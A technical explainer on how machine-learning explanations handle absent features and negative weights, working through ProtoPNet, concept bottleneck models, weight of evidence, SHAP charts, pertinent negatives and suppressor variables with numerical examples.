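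People are similarly brief when they explain things to each other. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues drew five design principles from research on human explanation, including parsimony, which means that an explanation should include only the most relevant facts. They took this principle from a survey of more than 250 papers, which found that machine-learning researchers underrate it. The fingerprint experiments are consistent with this, since students made less use of absent evidence even when they remembered it.

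These are good reasons to leave out most absent features, but weaker reasons to leave out all of them, because an absent feature can be among the most relevant facts.

### Models that avoid negative reasoning by design

Some researchers have built models that depend less on negative reasoning, so that nobody has to remove it from the explanation. The best-known example is ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. It compares patches of a photograph with prototypes, which are typical patches from the training photographs. For 200 species of birds, it has ten prototypes per species. Each prototype receives a similarity score for its best match anywhere in the photograph. The last layer of the network then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species.

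Training has three stages:

1. The network learns its prototypes while the weights in the last layer stay fixed. A species has a weight of 1 on its own prototypes and −0.5 on those of every other species. A sparrow that resembles another species' prototype therefore loses points, which pushes the network to find parts that are typical of one species only.
2. The training program replaces each prototype with the most similar patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can look at it.
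3. The program adjusts only the last layer, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that started at −0.5. Most of them end up close to zero.

Chen and colleagues justify the third stage as a way to avoid a "negative reasoning process", in which the model assigns a bird to one species because it does not look like another. Their argument is about good design and is not based on a test with readers. It also applies more to evidence against rival species than to missing parts, because a part missing from the photograph has a similarity score near zero and so adds almost nothing to any total, whatever its weight.

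One of their photographs shows what the negative weights do. It scores 3.954 for the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Using only these two scores, the totals are as follows:

| Weights (own species, other species) | Clay-coloured sparrow | Brewer's sparrow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −0.5 | 3.23 | −0.53 | 3.76 |
| 1 and 0 | 3.95 | 1.45 | 2.51 |
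| 1.5 and 0 | 5.93 | 2.17 | 3.76 |

The first and third rows have the same difference, and the network's probabilities depend only on differences between totals, so the weights 1 and −0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 and 0. Adding 0.5 to every species' weight on a prototype raises all the totals equally and changes no prediction. In a model with a separate total for each class, a negative weight is therefore partly a matter of convention, like the choice between 0/1 and −1/+1 coding. The penalty in the third stage still has an effect, because it also discourages giving rival species different weights on the same prototype.

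ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds ranged from 2.9 percentage points above that of the corresponding ordinary network to 3.5 points below it, depending on which of six networks it was built from. These differences reflect the whole design, including the prototypes. According to Chen and colleagues, the stage that shrinks the negative weights improved accuracy, so the losses are not evidence that avoiding negative reasoning reduces accuracy. *This looks like what?*, a 2025 review of models with prototypes, lists the simple linear last layer among the reasons people consider ProtoPNet interpretable, and a layer with few negative weights is simpler still.

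A concept bottleneck model first scores an input on named concepts, then makes its prediction from those scores with a linear layer. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) builds one from a language model. For a data set of sentences from film reviews, ChatGPT proposed 208 concepts, and the language model learned to score each sentence on all of them. Before the linear layer, a function called ReLU sets every negative score to zero.

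The stated reason is that "the negation of a concept introduces ambiguity". A negative score on "excellent acting", for instance, could mean that the review never mentions the acting or that it calls the acting terrible. Terrible acting should count against the film, but a failure to mention the acting should perhaps have no effect. This is close to Haslbeck and colleagues' point about fatigue, since a missing symptom is not the opposite of the symptom.

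The scores in this model are non-negative, but the weights in the last layer can have either sign, although training keeps most of them at zero. If a review scores 0.4 on "predictable plot" and that concept has a weight of −3 for the class "positive", the concept contributes −1.2 to the total for that class. A concept that is present can therefore count against a class, while an absent concept contributes nothing of its own. Absence still affects the prediction through the intercept, which is the total for a text that shows none of the concepts.

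The model's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model on all four data sets, and slightly higher on two. As with ProtoPNet, this result is for the complete method, so it does not isolate the effect of removing negative scores.

*VLG-CBM* (2024) describes a concept model for images that keeps negative concept scores and shows them to the reader. It normalises the scores before the last layer, and the explanation puts "NOT" before the name of any concept with a negative score. On the bird photographs, such concepts made up only 0.56% of the five strongest reasons for each prediction, compared with 23.10% in Label-free CBM, an earlier model of the same kind. A different training method can evidently make negative reasoning rare without forbidding it. "NOT" is a doubtful label if the normalisation subtracts an average, as it usually does, because a concept can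 be weaker than average and still be visible in the photograph.

A stricter design would forbid negative weights altogether. This may achieve little for a table with yes-or-no columns, because a risk model that cannot put −2 on "has siblings" can make the same predictions by putting +2 on "only child", if the table has that column. The restriction matters when no opposite column exists and the model has only one total. For example, a model that adds up points for a positive review would have to ignore the word "bad" if it had no column for the word's absence.

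### When a missing symptom is evidence

Human explanations do mention absent things. As an example of a natural explanation, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues say that the diagnosis would have been bronchitis if the patient had also had chest pressure. The missing symptom explains why the doctor rejected bronchitis.

Weight of evidence measures how much such an absence counts. Suppose a finding occurs in a share p of cases when a hypothesis is true and in a share q when the alternative is true. The two weights are

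finding present: log(p / q)

finding absent: log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, describe a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The first three symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, and the missing ones point to flu. The percentages below are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones:

| Finding | Share if the hypothesis is true | Share if the alternative is true | Weight if present | Weight if absent |
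|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputum (flu against pneumonia) | 30% | 90% | −1.10 | +1.95 |
| "masterpiece" (positive against negative review) | 4% | 1% | +1.39 | −0.03 |

The absence of sputum is stronger evidence than its presence would be. In this example, nearly everyone with pneumonia produces it, so a patient without it is unlikely to have pneumonia. The word "masterpiece" is more informative when present, and its absence is almost no evidence about a review because most positive reviews lack it too. Leaving out every absent feature is therefore nearly harmless for rare words but can be badly misleading for common symptoms.

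The weights add to the prior log-odds, the logarithm of the odds before anyone considers the finding. If flu is three times as common as pneumonia among patients with these symptoms, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability of flu is 75%. The absence of sputum multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.1 = 7, which raises them to 21 to 1, a probability of about 95%. An explanation that left out the absence of sputum could not account for the rise from 75% to 95%.

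The same absent feature can matter in one comparison but not in another. If 20% of people with a cold produce sputum, its absence has a weight of log(0.7/0.8) = −0.13 for flu against a cold, which is close to zero. A doctor would mention the missing sputum when explaining why the patient does not have pneumonia, but not when explaining why the patient has flu rather than a cold.

### What hiding a line does to the total

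If a developer deletes a line from a SHAP chart, the remaining contributions no longer add up to the prediction. For example, an invented film review contains "great" but neither "bad" nor "boring", and a linear model uses these three words as features. The average prediction is −0.4 in log-odds. "Great" contributes +1.2, "bad = 0" contributes +0.6 and "boring = 0" contributes +0.5, so the prediction is 1.9, or an 87% chance of a positive review.

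If the chart hides the absent words, the visible lines add up to 0.8, or 69%. That leaves 1.1 unexplained, almost as much as "great" contributes. A reader who sees a score of 1.9 next to a single bar of 1.2 may reasonably think the chart has a mistake.

A word-deletion explanation leaves out absent words and still adds up to the prediction because it starts from a text with every word removed. SHAP starts from an average text. To compare them, suppose "great" has a weight of 1.5 and occurs in 20% of reviews, "bad" has a weight of −2 and occurs in 30%, and "boring" has a weight of −1.25 and occurs in 40%. The intercept is 0.4. These weights and frequencies produce the contributions above.

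| Line | SHAP | SHAP with absent words hidden | Word deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| "great" | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| "bad = 0" | +0.6 | | |
| "boring = 0" | +0.5 | | |
| Total | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The word-deletion column assumes that the surrogate imitates the log-odds and fits them exactly, as it can for a linear model. It leaves nothing out, because the starting value includes the effect of lacking "bad" and "boring". This value is higher than SHAP's because a text without any of the three words is already more positive than the average review. Developers who want a chart without absent words should therefore change the reference value instead of deleting bars. The disadvantage is that the chart then compares the review with an empty text, which is not a realistic review, instead of with other reviews.

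Developers who want to keep the average as the reference can combine the hidden lines into one, such as "words not in this review: +1.1". The total is then correct, and one line replaces 14,850. However, opposite contributions can cancel out. If one absent word contributed +2 and another −2, the line would show zero. Developers could avoid this by using one line for the absent words that raised the score and another for those that lowered it.

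### Choosing which absences to mention

A few absent features may be worth listing on their own lines, and Dhurandhar and colleagues propose a way to find them. They call a feature a pertinent negative if it must be absent for the prediction to stay the same. Their example is Steve, "the tall guy with long hair who does not wear glasses". Steve lacks many other features, but not wearing glasses distinguishes him from Bob, who is also tall and has long hair.

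Their method starts from the input and searches for the smallest addition, δ, that would change the predicted class. It may only add things, never remove them. In one of their examples, a neural network recognises a handwritten 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn the digit into a 5. To find it, the method minimises

c × loss + β × ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ × ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

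The loss is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, and it stops falling once the other class leads by a chosen margin. The second and third terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it. It reconstructs inputs like its training data well and unusual ones badly, so the last term steers the search towards realistic additions. Without this term, the search could produce something close to an adversarial attack, in which a meaningless pattern of pixels changes the prediction.

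An absent feature with a large positive bar is not necessarily a pertinent negative. In the review above, the absence of "bad" contributes +0.6 and the absence of "boring" +0.5, so the two look almost equally important. Adding "bad" would lower the score from 1.9 to −0.1 and make the predicted class negative, but adding "boring" would lower it only to 0.65, which is still positive. Only "bad" is therefore a pertinent negative. Each bar depends on the word's weight and how common the word is, while the search for pertinent negatives depends on the weight and how close the prediction is to the boundary between the classes.

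Dhurandhar and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, possibly fraudulent invoices from a large company, and brain scans, and report that the explanations matched human judgement. However, the method needs a definition of "absent". This is simple for white digits on a black background, but for colour photographs they suggest treating the most common pixel value as empty, which raises the same problems as LIME's choice of a fill colour. The method also needs a predicted class that can change. A child-welfare score between 1 and 20 has no classes unless the user chooses a cutoff, such as the score above which the county usually investigates.

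The same paper also supports a limited version of leaving out negative weights. Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives, which support the predicted class, from features that count against it. They believe that someone who asks why a model chose a class mainly wants the evidence for that class, and that the evidence against it is secondary. By this reasoning, a chart should keep "bad = 0, +0.6" and could drop a present word with a negative bar.

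Whether to leave them out depends on what the reader wants to do. In Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example, the doctor is supposed to use the whole list of evidence to decide whether to trust the model. "No fatigue" is the only evidence against the diagnosis, so without it every item on the list would support the flu. The child-welfare screeners also weigh both sides of a case, so an explanation that shows only one side would be less useful to them.

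### Negative weights that cancel noise

Deleting features with negative weights may not be safe even if the reader only wants to know which features are associated with the outcome, because a negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is associated with the opposite outcome. The feature may be a suppressor variable, which has no statistical relation to the outcome but improves the prediction because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature.

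Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple case with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel contains the signal of interest, s, plus a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The second contains only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The best linear model therefore has a weight of 1 on the first channel and −1 on the second. Suppose the signal is either +1 or −1, the disturbance is either 3 or −3, and all four combinations are equally common. Both channels then have an average of zero, and the centred contributions are as follows:

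| Signal | Disturbance | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| −1 | 3 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| +1 | −3 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | +3 | −1 |

When the disturbance is 3, the second channel contributes −3 whether the signal is +1 or −1, so it cannot predict the signal on its own. But hiding its contribution would make the explanation misleading, because the only visible bar in the second row would be +2, although the prediction is −1.

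Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who chose where to cut from such weights could remove the wrong tissue, because a large weight does not show that a channel contains the signal. In their second example, the model gives an uninformative channel an even larger weight, twice that of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and combining the two channels with these weights raises it to 0.92.

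Both weights in that example are positive, so a rule against negative weights would not detect the suppressor. If the equipment recorded the second channel with its sign reversed, the weight would be −2 instead. Restricting the model to non-negative weights would then make its predictions worse, because it would have to ignore the channel and the correlation between its output and the class would fall back to 0.83.

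Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived a general formula for two features with correlated noise. Up to a common factor, the best weight on the suppressor is

−c × (s₁ / s₂)

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The weight is negative if the noise in both features rises and falls together, positive if it moves in opposite directions, and zero if it is unrelated. None of this depends on how the suppressor relates to the outcome, because it has no relation to it. They also showed that LIME and SHAP both credit the suppressor. The version of SHAP that accounts for dependent features, which Aas and colleagues recommend, does so as well.

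The covariance between each feature and the model's output measures how the two vary together. It is zero for the suppressor in the table above, because the output equals the signal and the second channel does not vary with the signal. Haufe and colleagues proposed this measure for linear models. It requires a sample of real inputs and describes the model across that sample, not a single prediction. A developer could show it next to a SHAP chart to tell readers which features vary with the predicted outcome.

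Yes-or-no features can be suppressors too. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may use age to correct for this. In an invented version, healthy people have a blood pressure of 120 if they are under 60 and 140 if they are 60 or over, and the disease adds 20. Half of the people are 60 or over, and a quarter of each age group have the disease. The model's score is

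blood pressure − 120 − 20 × (60 or over)

It equals 20 for everyone with the disease and 0 for everyone without it, and its average is 5. Here are two people who both have a blood pressure of 140:

| Line | Aged 40 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 5 |
| Blood pressure: 140 | +5 | +5 |
| 60 or over | FALSE, +10 | TRUE, −10 |
| Score | 20 | 0 |

For the 40-year-old, an absent feature with a negative weight raises the score. A reader could easily conclude that young people are more likely to have the disease, which is false in this example. But without the line about age, both people would have a total of 10, and the chart could not show why one is ill and the other healthy.

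The 2024 paper argues that an explanation method should credit a feature only if it has a statistical relation to the outcome, because people use explanations to look for causes or check for discrimination. A model that gives weight to someone's gender, for example, may only be removing the influence of gender from another feature. By the paper's standard, the line about age is an error, but it correctly describes the model's calculation, since changing the age while keeping the blood pressure fixed changes the score.

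Merging the two lines satisfies both requirements here. "Blood pressure compared with the norm for this age: 20 too high" would contribute +15 for the 40-year-old, bringing the score from 5 to 20, and this merged feature is associated with the disease. But someone has to notice that the model uses age as a correction. The weights alone are not enough to show this, because the same weights could come from data in which older people really have the disease less often. Merging is harder with images. In an example from *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), a model may use the background of a photograph, which shows the lighting, to correct the brightness of the object, and there is no ready name for that combination of pixels.
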